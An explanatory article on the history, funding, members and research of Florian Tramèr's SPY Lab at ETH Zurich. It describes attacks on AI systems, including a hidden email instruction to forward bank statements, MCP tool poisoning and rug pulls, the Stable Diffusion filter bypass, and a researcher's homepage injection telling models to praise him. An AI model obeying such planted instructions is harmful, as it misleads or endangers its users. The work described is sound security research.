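# The SPY Lab at ETH Zurich: how Florian Tramèr's research group was founded and grew

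## How Florian Tramèr came to ETH Zurich and set up the lab

The Secure and Private AI Lab, or SPY Lab, is a research group led by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr in the Department of Computer Science at ETH Zurich. The group studies how machine learning systems fail when someone attacks them or tries to extract private data from them. Its members often study these failures by designing their own attacks, which the lab says probe "the worst-case performance of a system" in order to understand it and make it safer.

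An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, files or a web browser. One example is an email assistant that can search the inbox, open attachments and send mail. Anyone judging whether the assistant is secure needs a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. A stranger who can only send the user an email is a much weaker attacker than an engineer at the company that built the model, and a defence against the stranger may not stop the engineer.

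The stranger can still send an email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the user's bank statements. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make it act against its user. If the assistant also filters spam, the stranger can alter a junk message slightly so that it gets through the filter. The altered message is an adversarial example, an input changed a little so that a model gets it wrong. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who words a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse, such as a convincing phishing email. In data poisoning, someone places harmful examples in the training data before the assistant exists, and the finished model misbehaves because of them.

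Three terms concern privacy. Suppose the company trained the assistant on its customers' emails. Memorization is the model's storing of pieces of that training data, which it may later reproduce, so that one customer's phone number appears in another customer's draft. Membership inference means working out from the model's behaviour whether a given email was in the training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an algorithm outputs. In the simplest form, developers pick a number ε and guarantee that adding or removing one person's emails makes no outcome of training more than e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.1, the limit is an increase of about 10%. With ε = 8, it is a factor of nearly 3,000, so a claim of differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

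### Lausanne and the copied models

Tramèr, born in 1991, studied at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland's other federal institute of technology. According to his published CV, he did his bachelor's degree there from 2009 to 2012, with the final year on exchange at Carnegie Mellon, and his master's from 2013 to 2015, with a thesis on algorithmic fairness under Jean-Pierre Hubaux. During the master's he also worked as a research assistant to the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay. He stayed with Hubaux for a year before starting a doctorate, and in that time he and four colleagues at American universities finished a paper that won a prize a decade later.

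In 2016, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML offered machine learning as a web service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and other people could send the model inputs and get predictions, in some cases for a fee. The model was supposed to stay secret. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked whether it did. They assumed that the attacker didn't know the training data or the model's parameters (its internal numbers) and could only send queries and read the answers. The attacker's goal was a copy that agreed with the original on close to 100% of inputs. The attacker might want to avoid paying per query, learn something about the private training data, or study a spam or fraud filter in order to evade it.

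Copying a model took little time or money. The team copied one model on Amazon's service in 70 seconds with 650 queries. The slowest of the four copies they reported, a decision tree at BigML, took about 35 minutes and 4,013 queries. BigML's minimum charge at the time was between 10 cents and 5 dollars per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so an attacker would have paid between about 40 cents and 20 dollars. All four copies matched the originals on every input the team tried.

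The services were vulnerable because they returned a precise confidence score along with a label such as "spam". A simple model like logistic regression weighs the input's features and turns the total into a probability, using a known formula with unknown numbers in it. Each score therefore gives the attacker an equation, and a model with *d* features has only *d* + 1 unknowns. Withholding the scores was the obvious fix, but the team could still copy a variety of models with more than 99% agreement, using up to 100 times as many queries.

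Tramèr and his co-authors attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they told the affected companies in February 2016, months before presenting the work. The models were tiny by present standards, and solving for a few hundred unknowns is not a practical way to copy a language model with hundreds of billions of them. But the paper received the Test of Time Award at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, in August 2026, according to the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*. Ristenpart, one of the co-authors, says there that companies selling access to systems like Claude and ChatGPT now face the same threat, and that designing interfaces that reveal less is still an unsolved problem.

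### Stanford and the thirteen defences

Tramèr moved to Stanford in 2016 for a doctorate with the cryptographer Dan Boneh. His 2021 thesis was titled "Measuring and Enhancing the Security of Machine Learning". Measuring that security turned out to be harder than most people in the field had assumed. The clearest evidence is a 2020 study by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

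Suppose a classifier *f* receives an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. An adversarial example is another input *x′* for which the distance ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is small but *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. Researchers had been proposing defences for years, and others had been breaking them almost as fast, usually because the inventors had tested only against weak, off-the-shelf attacks. The agreed remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. Researchers tested almost no defences this way in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020, so the newer defences ought to have been sound.

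Tramèr and three co-authors attacked thirteen defences from recent editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, and reduced the accuracy of each one well below what its inventors had claimed. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than a baseline model. The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. The original tests were inadequate because inventors commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

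One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, shows how a defence can look strong when it isn't. In each layer of the network, it keeps the largest signals and sets the rest to zero, so small changes in the input make the output change abruptly. Attackers normally use the gradient, the direction in which a small change does the most damage, but these abrupt changes make it useless. The network's errors remain, though, and an attacker can look for them with search methods that don't need a gradient.

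All thirteen defences failed, but the team had chosen them, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. The team picked defences that a top conference had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea, and it reported every case it had picked at the start, whatever the result. It also wrote to all the inventors before submitting the paper. In all but one case they acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the remaining case nobody had answered the first message. Tramèr and colleagues added that the ideas behind the defences might still have merit, but complained that nobody had shown it.

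They also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one must be tailored to its target by hand. Tramèr later received a grant to test a very similar claim.

### The appointment

The ETH Board, which governs ETH Zurich and EPFL, appointed Tramèr as a tenure-track assistant professor at its meeting of 22 and 23 September 2021. This is a fixed-term post that can become permanent after a review. The Board's *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2021) describes him as a doctoral student at Stanford, still completing his thesis. He took up the post in 2022. In between, he spent a year in Zurich as visiting faculty at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where Andreas Terzis hosted him.

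The only source that gives months is Humantic AI's *Florian Tramèr*, a machine-made career profile and a weak source. It puts him at Google from July 2021 to July 2022 and at ETH from August 2022, which agrees with the years in his CV. The July 2021 date conflicts slightly with the Board's description of him in late September 2021, unless he was still finishing his thesis after he started at Google, which seems likely.

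The Board briefly explained its decision. Tramèr worked where privacy, security and machine learning meet. His research on visual ad blockers, which spot advertisements by how they look, had attracted the industry's attention and influenced Adblock Plus, which has millions of users. He had also worked on the security of cryptocurrencies and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The Board also expected the appointment to improve the links between the department's research in IT security and machine learning. It was hiring a security researcher who attacked machine learning systems, and it did not mention language models or AI safety.

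### A lab without a founding date

Tramèr belongs to the department's Information Security Institute and to ZISC, the Zurich Information Security and Privacy Center, and he is associated faculty at the ETH AI Center. His first course at ETH was the Information Security Lab, which he has taught with colleagues since 2022. He began teaching Large Language Models in 2023, and Applied Cryptography and Privacy Enhancing Technologies in 2024.

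No founding date is available for the SPY Lab. The natural starting point is 2022, when Tramèr's professorship began, but the lab's name is harder to date. The oldest update visible on the lab's page at GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, is from 17 June 2024. The name is probably older, since the same page carries the official code for a competition held at a conference in April 2024. The page also has code for some earlier papers, but this is weak evidence of the name's age because people can move old code to a new account at any time.

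### Who pays for it

Tramèr's CV lists grants by year and leaves out the amounts. Some of the funders publish them and others don't.

- 2023: a project grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research. The CV gives no figure.
- 2024: $130,000 from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, for a benchmark of whether AI agents can design and carry out attacks that overcome published defences. Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* dates the award to September.
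- 2024: a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for work on prompt injection. The amount is not public.
- 2024: a grant from the AI Safety Fund, again with no public amount. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund holds more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.
- 2024: a grant from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, for a project named "Failure Modes in Superhuman Systems". FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* gives its four strands as data poisoning, consistency checks, model stealing and prompt injection, but no sum.
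- 2024: grants from Lightspeed and from the Foresight Institute. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* puts typical awards between $10,000 and over $300,000 and doesn't say where Tramèr's falls.

Open Philanthropy also gave a smaller grant of $25,000 for Tramèr and his doctoral student Javier Rando to run a competition on finding trojans, hidden triggers planted in a model, at the 2024 conference. Another $20,000, which Good Ventures lists without a date, went to a project led by Xin Chen and Tramèr on using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to generate prompt injections. The published amounts for ETH come to $175,000, which is probably a small part of the total.

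The $130,000 benchmark grant follows from Tramèr's earlier work on the thirteen defences. In 2020 he and his co-authors argued that breaking a new defence takes a person who reads the paper, studies the code and works out what to try. Four years later, the grant funded him to measure how much of that job a language model could do.

The Schmidt project, by contrast, aims to build defences. Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr* describes two products, guardrails against prompt injection and a formal programming framework to standardise them. The project was one of 27 in a $10 million programme that Schmidt Sciences announced in February 2025 in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). That averages about $370,000 per project, though nothing suggests an even split. The money paid for researchers' time and computing, according to Schmidt Sciences' *How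 to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, in which Tramèr also says that questions from the funder's staff during the application helped him think the problem through.

Some of these funders are connected. Open Philanthropy supplied the $12 million behind FAR.AI's grants, and Schmidt Sciences pays into the AI Safety Fund. Companies whose models the lab might attack also pay for some of its work, both through the fund and through research awards that Google and Amazon gave Tramèr in 2024. The fund's money reached the lab indirectly, because an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until 2025.

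### Why a security researcher works on AI safety

Most of the 2024 money came from people worried about the long-term dangers of AI, and their interest in Tramèr goes back to his time as a student. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for his and Boneh's research on machine learning security, a gift it called "a small nudge" to the field. It reasoned that studying the worst a model can do is a promising way to make sure models do the right thing in general, not only on the cases someone happened to test.

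Tramèr gives his own reasons in an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer* page. He writes that new capabilities can appear suddenly, taking AI systems from nearly useless to widely deployable in a very short time. This makes it hard to predict with confidence what the next systems will be able to do, so he thinks it makes sense to look for existential threats before they have fully appeared. He also argues that present systems already do harm, citing automated weapons, misinformation and growing inequality. Research on how to "stifle" an AI system could help with those problems now and prepare for worse ones.

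The research questions he lists are typical of a security researcher. He asks how anyone could test a system with superhuman abilities when no human can supply the correct answers. The consistency checks in the FAR.AI project are one approach, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, even if nobody knows the right answer. He also asks how outsiders can audit AI systems for flaws, as independent hackers do for ordinary software, if the most dangerous systems come from groups that work out of public view. Another question is whether developers can build a system that has some capabilities and provably cannot gain others. Finally, he asks whether AI systems could keep other AI systems in check, though he suspects that this may only "kick the can down the road".

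## Who joined the lab and where they went

Tramèr's January 2026 CV listed a group of nine: one postdoc, Avital Shafran, and eight doctoral students. An arrow beside one student, Javier Rando, pointed to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. None of the eight is known to have defended a thesis by July 2026, which is unsurprising because the lab began in 2022. Rando and Edoardo Debenedetti both took company jobs while still finishing their doctorates.

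Personal web pages go out of date quickly, so the table gives a date for each person's latest known position. In April 2026, the SPY Lab home page still listed Rando as a doctoral student and did not mention Anthropic, and its newest news item was eleven months old.

| Member | With Tramèr since | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Edoardo Debenedetti | 2022 | ETH Zurich (July 2026), after a job at the AI Sequrity Company (March 2026) |
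| Daniel Paleka | 2022 (first joint paper) | Doctoral student (January 2026) |
| Javier Rando | Autumn 2023 | Anthropic (July 2026) |
| Jie Zhang | Second half of 2023 | Doctoral student (January 2026) |
| Michael Aerni | 2024 or earlier | Doctoral student (January 2026) |
| Kristina Nikolić | 2025 or earlier | ETH Zurich and ETH AI Center (July 2026) |
| Egor Zverev | September 2025, with Tramèr as co-supervisor | Institute of Science and Technology Austria (July 2026) |
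| Lukas Fluri | January 2026 or earlier | Doctoral student (January 2026) |
| Pura Peetathawatchai | January 2026 or earlier | Doctoral student (January 2026) |
| Avital Shafran | January 2026 or earlier | Postdoc (January 2026) |

### Rando, from master's project to Anthropic

Javier Rando Ramirez reached ETH a year before Tramèr did. According to his *CV*, he came first in his class in mathematical engineering at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and started a master's in computer science at ETH in 2021. He also co-founded EXPAI, a startup whose software explained the predictions of AI systems. Open Philanthropy, later one of the lab's funders, paid $30,000 towards the master's.

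Rando did one of his master's projects with Tramèr, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He studied what happens if some of the raters are attackers, and in 2024 he and Tramèr published a paper on the subject as its only authors.

In between, he studied truthfulness in language models with the language researcher He He at New York University, on a $30,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He began his doctorate in autumn 2023 on a fellowship from the ETH AI Center, with Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan as joint advisers. That year he also helped teach a module on language model safety in Tramèr's Information Security Lab course.

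Rando worked with AI companies almost from the start. In January 2024 he joined OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outsiders who look for weaknesses in the company's models, as a contractor. That summer he interned on Meta's safety and trust team for generative AI. He marks three of his papers as work done at Meta, and Tramèr co-authored two of them.

He had joined Anthropic by January 2026. On 1 April 2026, his page described him as a safety researcher there, working on "emerging threat models" for language models, and as still finishing his doctorate. Consistent with this, his page in ETH Zurich's publication database, *Javier Rando Ramirez*, listed eight publications and no thesis in mid-March. He also takes on junior researchers through Anthropic's fellowship and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.

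Rando's home page contains a small prompt injection under the heading "For Language Models". It describes him as the best researcher of all time and adds that he should always be recommended for jobs in AI. He asks visitors to tell him if it makes a model with web access do anything funny.

### Debenedetti and the AI Sequrity Company

Debenedetti spent his last three years of high school as a cadet at the Italian Navy's military school, which he cites as one source of his interest in cyber-defence. He did his master's at EPFL, where in 2021 he worked on RobustBench, a public ranking of how well image classifiers withstand adversarial examples. He also interned at the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre of the Swiss defence procurement agency, armasuisse. Soon after starting his doctorate at ETH, he applied for a doctoral fellowship run by the campus and EPFL.

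He was in his second year at the time of EPFL's interview *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS*, around the end of 2023, so he must have started in 2022, when the lab was new. The fellowship put him in contact with the campus's researchers and paid for him to travel to conferences even when he had no paper to present. His project was on the security and privacy of machine learning in real products. He pointed out that these systems already had access to users' data and "will soon be able to act on their behalf".

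This was a good guess about where the field was going. By 2026 Debenedetti described his research focus as prompt injection and the security of AI agents. He was the lead author of AgentDojo, the lab's benchmark for attacks on agents, and CaMeL, a defence against such attacks. He had also spent time at Meta and Google.

In late March 2026 he was finishing his doctorate and working as a research scientist at the AI Sequrity Company, which sold protection against prompt injection. Businesses could add the product to their AI applications with a few lines of code and run it on their own machines to keep their data in-house. Its sales pitch included the line "Don't trust the model provider to enforce the rules."

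The company's website listed six people, headed by Ilia Shumailov, formerly a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Yiren Zhao, an assistant professor at Imperial College London. They were probably the founders, though nobody had that title on the site. The other four, including Debenedetti, were doctoral students. Shumailov had already worked with Debenedetti and Tramèr on CaMeL.

By 21 June 2026, Sequrity had announced in a banner on its site that it was winding down, without giving a reason. A July 2026 paper lists Debenedetti at ETH Zurich and mentions no company.

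### The students who stayed

Daniel Paleka was publishing with Tramèr by 2022, when the two of them, Rando and others tested the safety filter of an image generator. Much of his later work is on consistency checks, which are most clearly useful in forecasting. If a model predicts who will win an election next year, nobody can check the prediction today, but a model that gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance has certainly made a mistake. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea and was presented as a talk at ICLR in 2025. A publication list, *Daniel Paleka*, shows him moving towards privacy in February 2026, with a paper on using language models to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

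Michael Aerni studies what models reveal about their training data. He and Rando were joint lead authors of a paper on how much of that data a model repeats when nobody is trying to extract it. He has also worked on membership inference with Jie Zhang.

Zhang studied in China, where he took a bachelor's degree at Hainan University in 2020 and a master's in software engineering at Zhejiang University in March 2023. He probably started at ETH in the second half of 2023, since an early version of his *About Me* page, with news from July 2024, puts him in his first year there, and the January 2026 version puts him in his third. He describes his subject as the security and privacy risks of machine learning, now and as it develops. His *Selected Publications* include work on membership inference, on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, and on a benchmark of research-level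 mathematics that he built with Kristina Nikolić, the student Cezara Petrui and Tramèr.

Nikolić, who also belongs to the ETH AI Center, led a 2025 paper on whether jailbroken models give good answers. She has since moved to research on agents, where her main collaborator was a student from another institute.

Egor Zverev is a doctoral student at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria under Christoph Lampert. His earlier research was on getting language models to separate instructions from data, since prompt injection exploits their failure to do so. According to Zverev, Tramèr hosted him for a talk at ETH in March 2025 and became his co-supervisor that September through the doctoral programme of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Zverev spent the rest of the year in Zurich working on the security of agents. He and Nikolić later shared first authorship of a paper that ELLIS's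 *Publications* list includes among those at NeurIPS 2026.

### Master's students and visitors

Like Rando, Debeshee Das did research at the lab as a master's student. She graduated top of her year at the Indian Institute of Technology in Tirupati and began her master's at ETH in 2023. She worked with Tramèr and Zhang on flaws in how researchers test membership inference, and the work led to publications. She then took a summer internship at Snyk's Invariant Labs, a company with close links to Tramèr, where she worked on defences against prompt injection. This was probably in 2025, because she was in the second year of her master's and Snyk bought Invariant that June.

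Visiting researchers stay temporarily and keep their home supervisors. Tong, a doctoral student of Reza Shokri's at the National University of Singapore, was a visiting researcher in May 2026 and was interested in how AI systems remember and adapt to their users. MATS also lists Tramèr as a mentor, so people with no ETH connection can work with him through that program.

Andrei Baroian has given the fullest account of the lab by a junior member. He studied entrepreneurship at Tilburg and then computer science at Leiden, and came to Zurich to write his master's thesis. In Calculemus' *Frontier talks*, an undated interview that was online by July 2026, he says he was trying to hide powerful prompt injections inside images, and had to tell his supervisor that every attack had failed. They realised that this might be more useful than a success, because if text inside an image rarely hijacks a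 model, an assistant that reads a screenshot of an email should be safer than one that reads the pasted text. They immediately planned the paper on a whiteboard.

Baroian says the screenshot drastically reduces the chance of an injection, but he gives no figures. His attacks also failed before anyone thought of screenshots as a defence, so they weren't adaptive, unlike the attacks that broke the thirteen defences.

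He describes the mood as relaxed, serious and international. People keep up with AI news and discuss it every day at lunch. He calls the group "AGI/Claude-pilled", slang for taking artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) seriously and being very fond of Claude. Zurich's AI talks add to this atmosphere. In the week of the interview, he planned to hear speakers from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia and Google DeepMind.

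### Invariant Labs

Tramèr also helped lead Invariant Labs, a company that spun off from ETH in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). The other leaders were chief executive Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner, and Martin Vechev, who, like Tramèr, was an ETH professor.

Its main product, Guardrails, was a software layer around an AI agent that let developers monitor the agent and set rules for it. The rules could depend on context, so a developer could let an agent read the inbox and send mail, but stop it from writing to a stranger just after it had opened a stranger's message. The company also scanned servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and named two attacks on them. In "tool poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model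 reads and the user usually doesn't. In a "rug pull", the tool is harmless when the user approves it and changes afterwards.

On 24 June 2025, Snyk, a cybersecurity company whose customers are mostly software developers, announced that it had bought Invariant for its AI security platform and its new research arm (Snyk, 2025). Neither side disclosed the price. Fischer said his team was joining Snyk. The announcement doesn't mention a new role for Tramèr, who stayed at ETH.

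The company and the lab overlapped in research as well as leadership. Together with Debenedetti and Tramèr, Fischer and Beurer-Kellner co-wrote AgentDojo, which came out in the year of the spin-off, and a 2025 paper on safer designs for agents.

### Ties to the companies it studies

The lab looks for flaws in products made by companies that employ one of its members, supply co-authors for its papers and, according to its list of funders, pay for some of its research. These ties could make the lab less critical of the companies. Invariant could have had the opposite effect, because a business that sells protection for AI agents benefits when people think agents are unsafe. The price paid for Invariant is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much money Tramèr had at stake.

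Baroian, a master's student, said informally that "Everyone is a big fan of Claude and Anthropic, almost as a culture", which he attributed to the lab's focus on security. This is the most direct evidence of warmth towards a company, though it comes from one person. It suggests that new members join a group with a favourite company, but people can like a product and still attack it well.

The published work is more critical of the companies than the lunch conversation would suggest. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) is a good test, because two of its six authors, Rando and Matthew Jagielski, work at Anthropic. The paper gives Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator as examples of agents that browse the web, and calls such agents "highly susceptible to prompt injection attacks". It assumes that an attacker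 who gets any text in front of a language model can make it output whatever the attacker likes, which disregards the training Anthropic and OpenAI do to make their models resist. The proposed defence hides untrusted parts of a web page from the agent, so its security doesn't depend on how well the agent's model behaves.

Two of the three models the team tested as agents were versions of Claude, as was the separate model that read the hidden text. The lab may prefer Claude, or may have used it only because it is a common choice for this kind of work. Either way, the choice isn't a compliment to Anthropic, since the experiment was meant to protect the agents from a weakness they all share.

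Earlier papers also targeted commercial products. Paleka and Tramèr co-wrote a 2024 paper on stealing part of a production language model, and Rando was a joint lead author of one on extracting training data from models that companies had already released. In March 2024, well before Anthropic hired him, Rando and his collaborators reverse-engineered the Claude 3 tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces the model reads, by watching how the model's answers arrived.

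Company ties haven't stopped the lab from publishing unwelcome results, but their effect on its choice of projects is much harder to see. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic might prefer building a defence for Claude to looking for an embarrassing flaw in it, and a co-author at a company may need the employer's permission to publish. There is no sign that either has happened at the lab, but a project that nobody started would leave no public record. The lab's results are easier to check, because it publishes the code for AgentDojo and the web agent defence for anyone to run.

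## Projects from 2022 to early 2025: testing defences, privacy claims and language models

In August 2022 Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. It came with a safety filter meant to block explicit images. By October, Rando, Paleka and colleagues had shown in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) that the filter was easy to get around and checked only for sexual content, so it didn't block violence or gore.

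The filter was hard to assess because its makers had published the code without documentation. The code compares each new image with 17 "sensitive concepts" and blacks out the image if it is too close to any of them. But the release gave the concepts only as long lists of numbers, without the words they represented. A programmer building a drawing app for children could read all the code and still not know whether the filter covered violence or whether the app needed a second filter.

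Testing individual pictures doesn't show whether the filter blocks them deliberately. The filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and none when the team asked for Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead. This was a glitch, because the filter's comparison happened to place pictures of Trump near a blocked concept. But someone who saw only the blocked images couldn't have ruled out a deliberate rule about Trump.

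The developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit material. Rando and colleagues considered this a fair point but not a good enough reason to hide them. After publishing, they learned that a plain list of the words was in an online repository that the release didn't link to. They recommended practices from ordinary computer security, such as documenting safety features, keeping a public list of known failures and naming a contact for people who find new ones.

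### Finding mistakes without knowing the answers

The next project dealt with a harder case, in which the model is better than any human, so the tester can't recognise a wrong answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) set out consistency checks for such models.

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, it must be wrong somewhere, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group. It may have overrated Argentina's chance of winning, underrated its chance of getting through the group, or both, but the errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points. A tester can work this out without knowing anything about football. In general, the tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the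 model's answers break that relation.

The team used chess to test a system that was already superhuman, the leading engine Leela Chess Zero. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating the position doesn't change who is winning. The team generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of rotated and mirrored copies. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to mate.

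Using eight times as much computing for search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Looking for positions that provoke contradictions found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling, so a random test can make a strong system look safer than it is.

The team tested forecasting by putting 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. It scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

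| Rule | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities only rise or only fall, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple rules but only a little better on Bayes' rule. After the team told it to work out the opposite question before answering, its rate of strong contradictions on opposite questions fell to 2.9%, but its rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

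In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the team made the suspect's criminal record worse. A second model predicted violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it relied on most flipped half of the "no violation" verdicts.

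These language models are long out of date, and their failure rates don't apply to current ones. The method can also miss bad forecasters. A contradiction proves an error, but a useless forecaster that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on opposite or reworded questions.

### The forecasting follow-ups

In 2023 language models were still poor forecasters. By late 2024 several research groups had reported systems that rivalled people on prediction websites, and Paleka and Tramèr returned to the subject with five others. This time they measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each, and has to trade at those prices. A trader can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way,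 making a profit of 20 cents.

The actual measure uses a simulated market whose prices move as the trader bets, so the sure profit is smaller, about 4 cents here. For forecasts *p* and *q* of an event and its opposite, it is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The formula penalizes contradictions more near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score about 0.057, even though each pair's total is ten points away from 100%.

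To test whether more consistent models were also more accurate, the team compared each model's contradictions with its Brier score, a measure of error based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. On questions from prediction websites, one check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the error, which is high for a test that can be run without knowing the outcomes. Other checks correlated much less strongly with error. On questions made from news reports, the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36, so the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

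Some of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better at both. When the team adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with each other, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. The checks are probably more useful for comparing forecasters than for training them.

The accuracy figures in this work came from backtesting, which means asking a model about past events that it isn't supposed to know about. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (June 2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues explained how the timing of a backtest can reveal the answers. For example, one question from 2021 was "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" A model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the graders couldn't yet have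 confirmed a yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way.

Search tools leak information about later events too. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 still favoured pages about American politics, although the date became strongly linked to that subject only after the Capitol riot of 2021. A model can also look as good as human forecasters by copying their published forecasts.

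Paleka and colleagues counted their own 2024 news questions as flawed data, because news reports seldom cover things that didn't happen. This weakens the 2024 results on those questions. The website questions are less exposed to the Queen Elizabeth problem, because the team kept only those originally due to be settled within the test period.

### Privacy for the worst-off record

The lab found a different measurement problem in privacy research. Differential privacy offers a guarantee but usually makes a model less accurate, so many researchers have proposed defences that have no guarantee and are judged by tests instead, usually membership inference. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argued in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that these tests measured the wrong thing.

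A hospital might train a model on 10,000 patients that reveals with certainty that one of them was in the data and protects the rest perfectly. The model then exposes 0.01% of patients. If the hospital adds 90,000 more patients and the model protects them all, the figure drops to 0.001%. This average makes the model look ten times more private, although the exposed patient is no better off.

Real data is uneven in the same way. The team examined 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. They allowed the attack to wrongly flag only one in a thousand images that weren't in the training data. Under that limit, it identified 4% of the training images overall, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The exposed images tended to be unusual, such as a boat on land or a picture of people labelled "truck".

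Training 20,000 models for every defence would take too much computation, so the team planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones, and trained 64 models per defence. It also adapted the attack when necessary. HAMP, for example, scrambles a model's confidence scores, so the team used an attack that relies only on the predicted labels. The table gives the share of training records that the attacker identified, with the same one-in-a-thousand limit on false positives.

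| Defence | Standard test, average record | New test, most exposed records | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised learning (two versions) | 2.0% and 5.8% | 65.0% and 40.6% | 88.4% and 88.1% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
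| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

Data-free distillation seems private because it trains the final model only on synthetic images. It ranked first among the five defences in the standard test but second to last in the new one.

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a model with differential privacy, limits how much any one record can change the model at each training step and adds random noise. Inventors of rival defences had compared their work with weak versions of DP-SGD, none more than 80% accurate. Aerni and colleagues used newer techniques and much less noise. Their ε was above 3,000 for the medium-accuracy version and above 100 million for the high-accuracy version, so the formal privacy guarantee was worthless. In practice, DP-SGD still protected data much better than its rivals. HAMP, the best of the five, exposed ten times as many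 canaries as the medium-accuracy version at about the same accuracy.

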